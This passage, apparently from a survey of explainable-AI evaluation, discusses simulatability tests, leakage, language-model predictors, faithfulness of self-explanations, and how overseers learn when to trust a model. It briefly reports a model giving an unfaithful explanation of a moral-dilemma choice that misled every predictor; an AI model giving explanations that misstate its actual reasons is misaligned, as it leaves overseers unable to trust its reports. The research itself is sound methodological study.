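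On the full set of 120, the same rule would match the model on all 80 easy questions and 20 of the hard ones, for a score of 0.83. The expert could get the same score by predicting the right answer every time. So a vague expectation that models fail on hard questions adds 40 points on the balanced set and nothing in ordinary use. If the researchers had also taken all the right answers from hard questions, the expert's rule would score 0.50. Comparing scores before and after an explanation also helps, provided participants use the same rule both times.

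### Wrong labels and odd errors

When researchers select a model's errors, they also select mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 two-option questions, but the key is wrong on 10 of those 950. The researchers will count 60 errors, but 10 of those answers are correct. If they add 60 answers marked right to make a balanced set, the key is wrong on 8% of the items, compared with 1% of the original questions. The model is actually right on 70 of the 120 items, so an expert using the own-answer strategy would score 58% instead of 50%.

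Scores for judging correctness are affected more, because an overseer who gives the right answer to one of these 10 questions loses a point for it. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem in images of medium difficulty that one group had misjudged. About 63% of those images had debatable labels. The remedy is to have experts check the answer key before the test. They can limit the work by starting with the items counted as errors, of which there are only 60 in this example.

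Even genuine errors may not be typical of a model's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues' hard images often showed partly hidden objects, unusual examples of common things, or scenes that could reasonably fit several categories. A person might distrust the model because such an image looks strange, without being any better at catching its more ordinary mistakes. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing right and wrong answers that are similar in other ways.

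Nguyen and colleagues did this only in part. Participants could see the classifier's confidence score. In the medium group, right and wrong labels had the same range of confidence, 0.4 to 0.6, so participants had to rely on something else to tell them apart. In the easy group, right labels had high confidence and wrong labels had low confidence, so participants could get the answer from the score. The pattern was reversed in the hard group, where following the score led to the wrong answer.

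This kind of matching won't remove every shared error, because a person and a model can choose the same wrong answer on questions of any difficulty.

### What a baseline without explanations adds

On an ordinary, unbalanced test, comparing people's predictions with and without an explanation removes the effect of what they already knew, but not the effect of what they learn about the subject from the explanation. Suppose a model is right on 90% of two-option questions, and people who use the own-answer strategy are right on 70%. If their errors are independent of the model's, they will correctly predict 66% of its answers (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). If an explanation raises their own accuracy to 80% but teaches them nothing about the model, they will predict 74%. The comparison would show an 8-point gain in simulatability. On an error-balanced set, the score would be 50% both times.

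This could easily happen with one of the explanations that Nguyen and colleagues tested, which showed three training images from the class the model had predicted. Someone who had never heard of a lorikeet could see what one looked like. The images are a good way to help people check a label, but they may help by teaching people about birds rather than about the model.

Nguyen and colleagues also included a control group that saw heatmaps from a separate program, which highlighted the most prominent object in the image and took no account of the classifier. Across all the ImageNet images, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% for people with only the label and confidence score. With this control, the researchers could check whether a gain from Grad-CAM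 came only from people looking more carefully when anything is highlighted, but Grad-CAM produced no real gain.

Another approach is to choose a task that nobody knows anything about, so people cannot use prior knowledge to predict the AI's decisions. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves, each with a peak or a valley at a random position, hidden among random fluctuations of similar size. The simulated AI put peaks in one class and valleys in the other. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people with fully correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the AI's decisions on 20 new curves.

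However, the simulated AI never made a mistake, so someone who had learned the true difference between the classes would make the same predictions as someone who had learned how the AI worked. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness separately in a future study. They also asked participants to describe the AI's rule, and only 12 of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the decisions with fully correct heatmaps described it correctly.

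### Asking both questions

A more direct way to separate the two abilities is to ask each participant what the model will answer and what the right answer is, then score both responses separately on the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did this with Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds. For each photograph, 50 participants saw four heatmaps, each for a different candidate species. The researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to use the heatmaps. This also ruled out a baseline without explanations, because participants would have had no basis for choosing.

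When the model was right, participants identified the correct species 71.2% of the time and the model's choice 69.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing. Participants could learn something from the heatmaps about what the model had chosen, but almost nothing about whether that choice was correct. Averaging over both halves would give 48.8% for the correct species and 61.4% for the model's choice, which would hide the drop to near chance in identifying the correct species when the model was wrong.

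Tomczyk and colleagues adapted the same task for their 2026 pilot and also report two scores, but they calculated both from one answer. Participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. A choice counted towards "true class picked" if it was correct, and towards simulatability if it matched the model's prediction. The two scores can therefore differ only on trials where the model was wrong. The reported rates imply that this was 49 or 50 of the 99 trials for each method. The last column below, calculated from the same rates, shows how often participants picked the model's wrong answer.

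| Explanation | True species picked, model right | True species picked, model wrong | Model's species picked, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 57% | 30% | 46% |
| ProtoViT | 54% | 24% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 49% | 32% | 28% |
| PDiscoFormer | 30% | 20% | 37% |

IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own method, had the highest simulatability score, 51.5% over all trials. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that its explanations make the model's decisions easier to anticipate. But the participants were asked to identify the true species, not to anticipate the model's choice, and the instructions warned them that the model might favor a different species. For that task, the explanation misled the 46% who picked the model's answer when it was wrong. That figure could therefore be evidence that the explanations are informative about the model or that they persuade people to accept its mistakes.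 The sample was also small. IsoPartFormer was significantly better than only PDiscoFormer at helping participants pick the true species, and the researchers report no significance test for simulatability.

Asking two separate questions avoids this ambiguity. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did this, with 3,800 participants. People saw the details of a New York apartment and guessed what price a model would predict. They then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences between the randomly assigned groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

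People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, but they weren't better at using it. On typical apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw eight features and no formula, although following the model more closely would have improved their accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual.

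The order of the questions may matter too. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the odd apartments. Collecting people's own answers first is the cleanest way to measure how much of their prediction score comes from the own-answer strategy, but it may also make them better overseers.

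## Language models used as the predictors

Unlike a person, a language model retains nothing between separate prompts, so researchers can collect its own answer, its prediction without an explanation and its prediction with one, without any of them affecting the others. Language models are also cheap to run, which allows much larger tests than Hase and Bansal's. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o-mini through 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

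*Automated simulatability* means judging an explanation by how well it helps a language model, instead of a person, predict the task model's outputs. However, the predictor is often good enough at the task to rely on the own-answer strategy. When predicting the outputs of a film review classifier, for example, it would find it much easier to decide whether a review is favorable than to work out from a few examples where the classifier misreads reviews.

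### Explanations that give away the answer

An early version of the method had a different problem because a model's explanation could give away its answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this *leakage*. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, they trained T5, a language model from Google, to predict the outputs of models that answered questions and explained their answers in plain English. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so anyone could name the model's answer from it without reading the question.

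A good explanation usually mentions its conclusion, so leakage isn't necessarily a fault. T5 could recover the answer from about 85% of human-written explanations on one dataset and 97% on another. But leakage makes plain accuracy a poor measure, since an explanation that consisted only of the answer would get a perfect score.

*Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) uses three predictions for each item: one from the question alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. An item counts as leaking if T5 predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is T5's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with the question alone. Hase and colleagues calculate this gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then average the two:

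LAS = ½ (gain on non-leaking items + gain on leaking items)

Suppose 850 of 1,000 explanations leak. On those items, the explanations raise T5's accuracy from 70% to 98%, a gain of 28 points. On the other 150, they lower it from 60% to 44%, a loss of 16 points. The overall gain is 21.4 points, but LAS is only 6, because it gives the 150 items that don't leak the same total weight as the 850 that do.

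This reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it. In the leaking group, an explanation that only names the answer still counts as helpful on every item that T5 would otherwise have missed. Even so, the adjustment changed the results a great deal. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, T5 could predict 93.7% of one type of task model's outputs when given that model's explanations, but the explanations had an LAS of −15.8. Human explanations scored 4.3 on this task and 14.7 on the common-sense questions.

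To check whether T5 was a fair substitute for people, three of the researchers played its role on 600 items. They gave 1,800 responses, covering less than 1% of the data. They agreed with T5 fairly well about which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53), but less well about which ones helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human predictor, while 104 made no difference, often because the person could already predict the output from the question. A language model may therefore need explanations that a person doesn't.

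### Scores without any information about the model

ConSim avoids leaking individual answers by withholding explanations at test time. It evaluates *concept-based explanations*, which use words to describe patterns in a model's internal activity, such as "teeth" and "dentistry" for a pattern that pushes a classifier of biographies towards "dentist". The predictor first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts the model associates with each class. It then sees 20 learning texts with the model's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs for new test texts. The model is wrong on half of the learning and test texts combined.

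When the prompts contained the real names of the classes, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. The researchers suspected that the model was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion by repeating the experiment with six datasets, four open-weight predictors and two more types of explanation (lists of influential words and written rationales). They also used a prompt that gave only the task description and class names, so a predictor could learn nothing from it about the particular model. Predictors given this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

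A score that high requires matching many of the model's errors. If a predictor matches a share *r* of the model's right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, its score on a balanced set is 0.5*r* + 0.5*w*. Matching every right answer contributes only 0.5, so to reach 0.7 the predictor must get the other 0.2 from the questions the model got wrong. That requires *w* to be at least 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the predictor matches only 90% of the right answers, it must match 50% of the errors, as in the 120-question example.

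These predictors must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the task model, or at least disagreed with the answer key on many of the same texts. This could happen if those texts are ambiguous to both. Measuring the error consistency between each predictor and the task model would show how much of the score comes from this overlap.

The results on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, look very different but probably have the same cause. When the prompt gave only the class names, every predictor agreed with the correct label on more than 90% of the reviews. But across all the prompts, agreement with the task model was between 45% and 53%. Modern language models classify these reviews easily, so they share few of the smaller classifier's mistakes, and they score about 0.5 by classifying the reviews themselves. A predictor that solves the task instead of simulating the model can therefore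 get a middling or a high score, depending on how many errors the two share.

Adding examples and explanations changed little. On average, predictions made with different prompts agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time. The concept-based explanations typically raised the scores of three of the four predictors by only one to three points. Every type of explanation lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

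Either the explanations contained little useful information or the predictors didn't use it. Poché and colleagues can't rule out the first possibility, but one comparison favors the second. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the most important concept for "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method gave "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most on short comments labelled with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor can't easily tell which emotion applies by reading the text.

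Researchers can try telling the predictor not to solve the task itself. In one version of their prompt, Poché and colleagues told the predictors to reproduce the classifier's output even when they would otherwise disagree, and scores generally went down. Perhaps the instruction led them to predict mistakes without a good way to tell where the classifier would make them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) similarly tells its predictor that the goal is to predict the AI's behavior, "not to answer the question yourself". Such an instruction makes the task clear, but researchers still need to check that it changes what the predictor does.

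### Hiding the names of the classes

ConSim solved this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A predictor may recognize a surgeon's biography, but it has to infer which label means "surgeon" from the examples and explanations. With these anonymous labels, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

However, an explanation can improve predictions just by revealing what the labels mean. To demonstrate this, the 2026 replication included a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*, in which the only concept for each class is its own name. When the prompt already contains the real names, this baseline adds only the information that the model associates "surgeon" with "surgeon", and it scored within 0.002 of no explanation. When the labels are anonymous, it shows that Class_0 goes with "surgeon", so the predictor can go back to classifying biographies.

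This empty explanation beat every real method. With anonymous labels, it scored on average 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best concept-based method. Most of the differences between methods also appeared only when the labels were anonymous. ConSim's ranking may therefore partly reflect how easily a predictor can guess the name of a class from each method's words. Words like "dentistry" and "teeth" would make this very easy. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal them.

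Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline, or a similar one, whenever researchers hide the names of the classes. They also recommend oversampling the task model's errors. Half the examples in their own test sets were errors, but with three classes, a test set would need two wrong outputs for every right one to cancel the advantage of subject knowledge.

They also recommend using several language models as predictors, favoring the better ones, and reporting results for each, since someone who had tested only Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that explanations do harm. They recommend repeating the test with enough random samples and reporting the size of each effect, because a one-point gain can be statistically significant without being useful. Finally, they recommend choosing new or difficult tasks that a predictor can't easily solve from what it already knows.

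None of the predictors had more than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned step by step before answering. Larger predictors might be better at simulating another model, but they would also be better at solving the task, so it isn't clear that the shortcut would become less of a problem.

### Measuring the gain from an explanation

A language model can also explain its own answers, and researchers want to know whether these self-explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with counterfactual simulation. The predictor guesses the task model's answer to a slightly different question, once without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and once with it. The researchers then calculate the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

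NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation)/(1 − accuracy without explanation)

Explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG was 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG would mean that they made predictions worse. Dividing by the possible improvement can change how the models rank. Gemini 3 Flash's explanations produced a smaller gain than Qwen 3 8B's (7.81 points against 8.14) but a higher NSG (30.8% against 29.2%), because the predictors had less room to improve for Gemini 3 Flash.

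The experiment covered 18 task models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In most datasets, each question described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The second question in each pair changed at most two details from the first, such as the patient's age. NSG was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. It varied more between datasets, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about car accidents to 42.8% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, the explanations of one Google model, Gemma 3 12B, made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

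Some explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the task model, and in 7.7% for GPT-5.2. If the predictors were each wrong 18% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in only about 0.02% of cases. Their errors are clearly correlated, but the explanation may not always be the cause. The definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so the count may include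 cases where the task model behaved in a way nobody expected.

### What the baseline leaves in

When a language model is the predictor, the difference between its accuracy with an explanation and its accuracy without one still includes the effect of what the explanation teaches about the subject, as it does with human predictors. The difference also includes any gain that comes from the predictor no longer making some unrelated mistake.

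The results for the five predictors show how much such a correction could matter. In this table, the false change rate is the percentage of pairs with unchanged answers for which the predictor said the task model would change its answer. The normalized gains are calculated from the rounded accuracies, and the last two predictors made fewer predictions than the others.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | False changes without | False changes with |
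|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the task model's answer would change, perhaps because a changed detail looks like it should matter. Explanations roughly halved this error for the three weaker predictors. If the task model's answer stayed the same on 65% of the pairs, the drop in wrongly predicted changes would account for Qwen3-32B's entire gain of 11.9 points. Mayne and colleagues rightly regard this as a benefit of explanations, but a predictor could avoid the error completely by always predicting the same answer, without knowing anything about the model's reasons.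 Separate scores for pairs where the answer changed and pairs where it didn't would show whether explanations helped with both.

The table also shows that the gain depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about half as many points as the others, and normalizing didn't close the gap. An NSG of 30% therefore reflects both the explanation and the set of predictors used.

Mayne and colleagues tested more directly whether the gain came from information about the particular model. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements did slightly worse in all five families, whereas they should have done as well if any sensible justification helped equally. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0%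 and 33.2%.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's stressed several factors, including low pay and a junior position. The second question described the employee as having more education and more time at the company. All five predictors correctly anticipated GPT-5.2's answer to this question after reading its own explanation, but all five predicted that answer incorrectly after reading Claude's.

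This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them. But across the five families, other models' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the NSG that self-explanations did. Some of this shared gain may reflect information about the task model, because two models that give the same answer may have similar reasons for it. The rest could come from general knowledge of the subject or from fewer false changes. The safest measure of model-specific information is the difference in NSG between the two kinds of explanation, which ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

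The choice of the second question also matters. Mayne and colleagues cite a warning example from a 2024 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues. A model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The model is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting its answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. A predictor that has the correct weight, one gram, will probably assume that the model has it too. This is the own-answer strategy, and it would succeed or fail regardless of how faithful the explanation was.

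Limiting the changes to two details of the original question reduces this problem. When the researchers allowed more changes, NSG fell steadily, as one would expect if the explanation covered less and less of what the predictor needed to know. But even a small change leaves some of the problem. If the new patient has high cholesterol and the explanation never mentioned cholesterol, the predictor has to rely on its own medical knowledge.

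### Human and model judges

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same kind of test to people. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge and produced follow-up questions in seven ways. In three, a language model wrote a variation freely. The other four each made a specific kind of change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. The researchers showed 28 participants answers by GPT-4, which they described as a robot, and told them to predict the robot's answer instead of giving their own.

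The participants' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference is about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the robot's next answer.

Two language-model judges given the same kind of task improved far more after seeing explanations, by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. These figures may overstate how much they learned about the task models. The judges could decline to guess, and if declining counted as a failure, some of the gain may come from guessing more often. Before it saw explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on one type of follow-up question was 40.5%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the lower figure would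 make sense if the judge often declined.

On the questions that people also answered, the model judge made the same prediction as the human participant about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. Two coin tosses would match 50% of the time. ConSim had already acknowledged that it had no proof that people would rank explanations in the same order as language models do. These results suggest that a large gain for a language model is weak evidence that people would benefit.

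Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used only language models as judges. Three small open-weight models answered questions about a passage, and the main judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Showing the judge the step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

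This conflicts with the earlier study, in which explanations written afterwards were as useful as step-by-step reasoning. It also differs from Mayne and colleagues' finding that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users were more useful than their reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. When two questions concern the same passage, reasoning about the first can reveal facts that answer the second. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge at first predicted that the model would give a date. It then read in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and from this fact about the passage it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

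Here too, reasoning by a different model was nearly as useful as the predicted model's own. When the judge read Llama 3's reasoning but predicted the answers of the other two models, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average. Those models' own reasoning had raised it by 18.4 and 22.3 points, an average of 20.3, so Llama's reasoning provided about 90% of the benefit. This is close to the figures from Mayne and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks and models were different. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

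### Questions that the right answer does not settle

Another way to block the shortcut is to ask about something other than the model's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, started with unexpected model behavior on ordinary prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B said that a short function returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The predictor had to estimate how likely a given edit was to change the behavior.

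Knowing the correct range doesn't answer that question. The test also included similar numbers of edits that made a large difference and edits that made little or none, and the investigator had thought all of them worth trying. A predictor that knows what tends to confuse language models in general can still do well without knowing this particular model. To account for this, Karvonen and colleagues compared predictors that saw only the conversation with predictors that could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity.

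None of the tools improved the predictions. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than those in the ConSim replication. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The predictors used the tools, but misleading or incomplete information cancelled out the useful information. The tools often identified both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, without connecting them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior.

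## Knowing when to trust a model without knowing the answer

*Reliability knowledge* means knowing where a model tends to be right and where it tends to be wrong. The nurse who refuses a model's advice on dialysis patients has it. She doesn't need task knowledge or the ability to predict the model's exact output.

Suppose a company uses a model to translate Finnish contracts into English. A Finnish lawyer who has never used the model has task knowledge and can translate every clause, but doesn't know which clauses the model will get wrong or what it will write. A filing clerk who reads no Finnish has noticed that the model always translates one word as "guarantee". The clerk can predict that part of the output exactly, but doesn't know whether it is correct. The office manager doesn't read Finnish either, but she has seen which translations the lawyers send back. She knows that the model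 is dependable on delivery dates and poor on liability clauses, so she sends the liability clauses to a human translator. She has reliability knowledge, although she couldn't translate those clauses or say what mistakes the model would make in them.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

The office manager could rely on a long record, but people often judge a model from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. Let *b*(*x*) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer question *x* correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to another question, *x*′, the belief becomes *b*(*x* | *x*′), which Vafa and colleagues call the *human generalization function*.

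These beliefs matter because people choose which questions to give a model. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so a model's accuracy is the sum of *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) over all questions, where *p*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of the test and *c*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In ordinary use, the mix of questions depends on what people believe about the model *f*, so *h*(*x* | *f*) replaces *p*(*x*). A better model can answer more questions correctly, but it can also lead people to ask it questions it can't answer.

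In an example from the paper, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do all three subjects. If there are 30 questions in each subject, the results are:

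| Model | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger | 90 | 60 | 30 | 67% |

The stronger model is at least as good on every question, yet it is less accurate on the questions it receives. But it gives twice as many right answers, so the user isn't necessarily worse off. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the stronger model scores 60 − 30*c* and the weaker one scores 30, so the user does better with the weaker model only if *c* is greater than 1.

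Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen. That depends on what people actually believe, which the researchers measured with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

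Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used those pairs more often. BERT became fairly good at finding them, so people's generalizations must follow some pattern.

The researchers then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to compare eight models. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model when more than 50% confident in it. For users who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best (0.392). At that threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong, so both figures imply that people would be a little over 60% confident in the model's wrong answers. This high confidence matters more than the ranking, because the gap between the models is small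 and all eight date from 2023 or earlier.

People can misplace their confidence in a model by assuming that it finds the same things hard as people do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was uncorrelated with how hard people found the problems. Participants were still less confident in ChatGPT on problems that people found harder, though their confidence fell about half as steeply as when they were predicting another person's success.

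In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 problems to a person or an AI and told them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Participants could learn the best policy without solving any problems, though the problems were color-coded by difficulty, which made the pattern unusually easy to spot.

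*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, their average predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. They projected human choices onto the model when predicting its behavior, which resembles the own-answer strategy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues asked 577 people to generate diagrams with an AI, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors relied on the AI less. Participants also generally expected more complex diagrams to take more attempts. Planted errors help researchers study how people react to failure, but not whether people would anticipate the mistakes a current model makes by itself.

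### Learning where a model fails

Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, studied whether people could learn a model's *error boundary*, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. In their game, objects of different shapes, colors and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants couldn't use prior knowledge to judge the objects themselves.

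A participant could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button. Accepting earned 4 cents if the verdict was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The button gave the correct verdict but earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

On average, participants got better with practice at knowing when to trust Marvin. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that color didn't matter. Participants earned more when all the errors fell under one combination of features, such as red and square, than when they fell under two. They earned less when the objects had more features.

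Participants had much more trouble when Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects inside the error boundary and 15% of those outside it. The share making the best choice stayed near 50%. This may be partly because accepting a verdict outside the boundary now earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so learning the pattern gained them little. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, so the results probably overstate how well people in general would learn.

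A language model's errors are likely to be less regular than Marvin's. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for error patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill they required. They considered a skill worth warning people about if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. Leaving aside one skill with 0% accuracy, GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a warning about that skill would miss almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

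### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers can measure how well people know when to trust a model by asking them how likely each of its answers is to be right. Good *calibration* means that these probabilities match how often the model is right. If someone is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 should be correct. Good *discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

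A common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For discrimination, they often use the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

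Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. One overseer accepts them all with complete confidence. Another accepts them all with 90% confidence. A third accepts 74 answers with 97% confidence and flags the other 26 as likely mistakes, though she is 69% confident that each is right.

| Overseer | Verdicts correct | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
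| Accepts all, 100% confident | 90% | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10 points | 0.50 |
| Accepts all, 90% confident | 90% | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Flags 26 answers | 80% | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | under 1 point | 0.80 |

Someone who always defers to the model scores 90%, the model's own accuracy, and catches none of its errors. A judge in a debate experiment who always deferred to a single AI adviser would likewise miss all of the adviser's errors. Being 90% confident in every answer gives perfect calibration, but it requires knowing only the model's overall accuracy.

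The overseer who flags 26 answers may be the most useful, even though she has the lowest share of correct verdicts because 18 of the answers she flags are right. Under the payoffs in the Marvin game, she would earn 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents by accepting every answer. She would earn 72 × 4 − 2 × 16 = 256 cents by using the compute button for the flagged answers and accepting the rest. A flag should therefore lead to a check rather than an automatic rejection.

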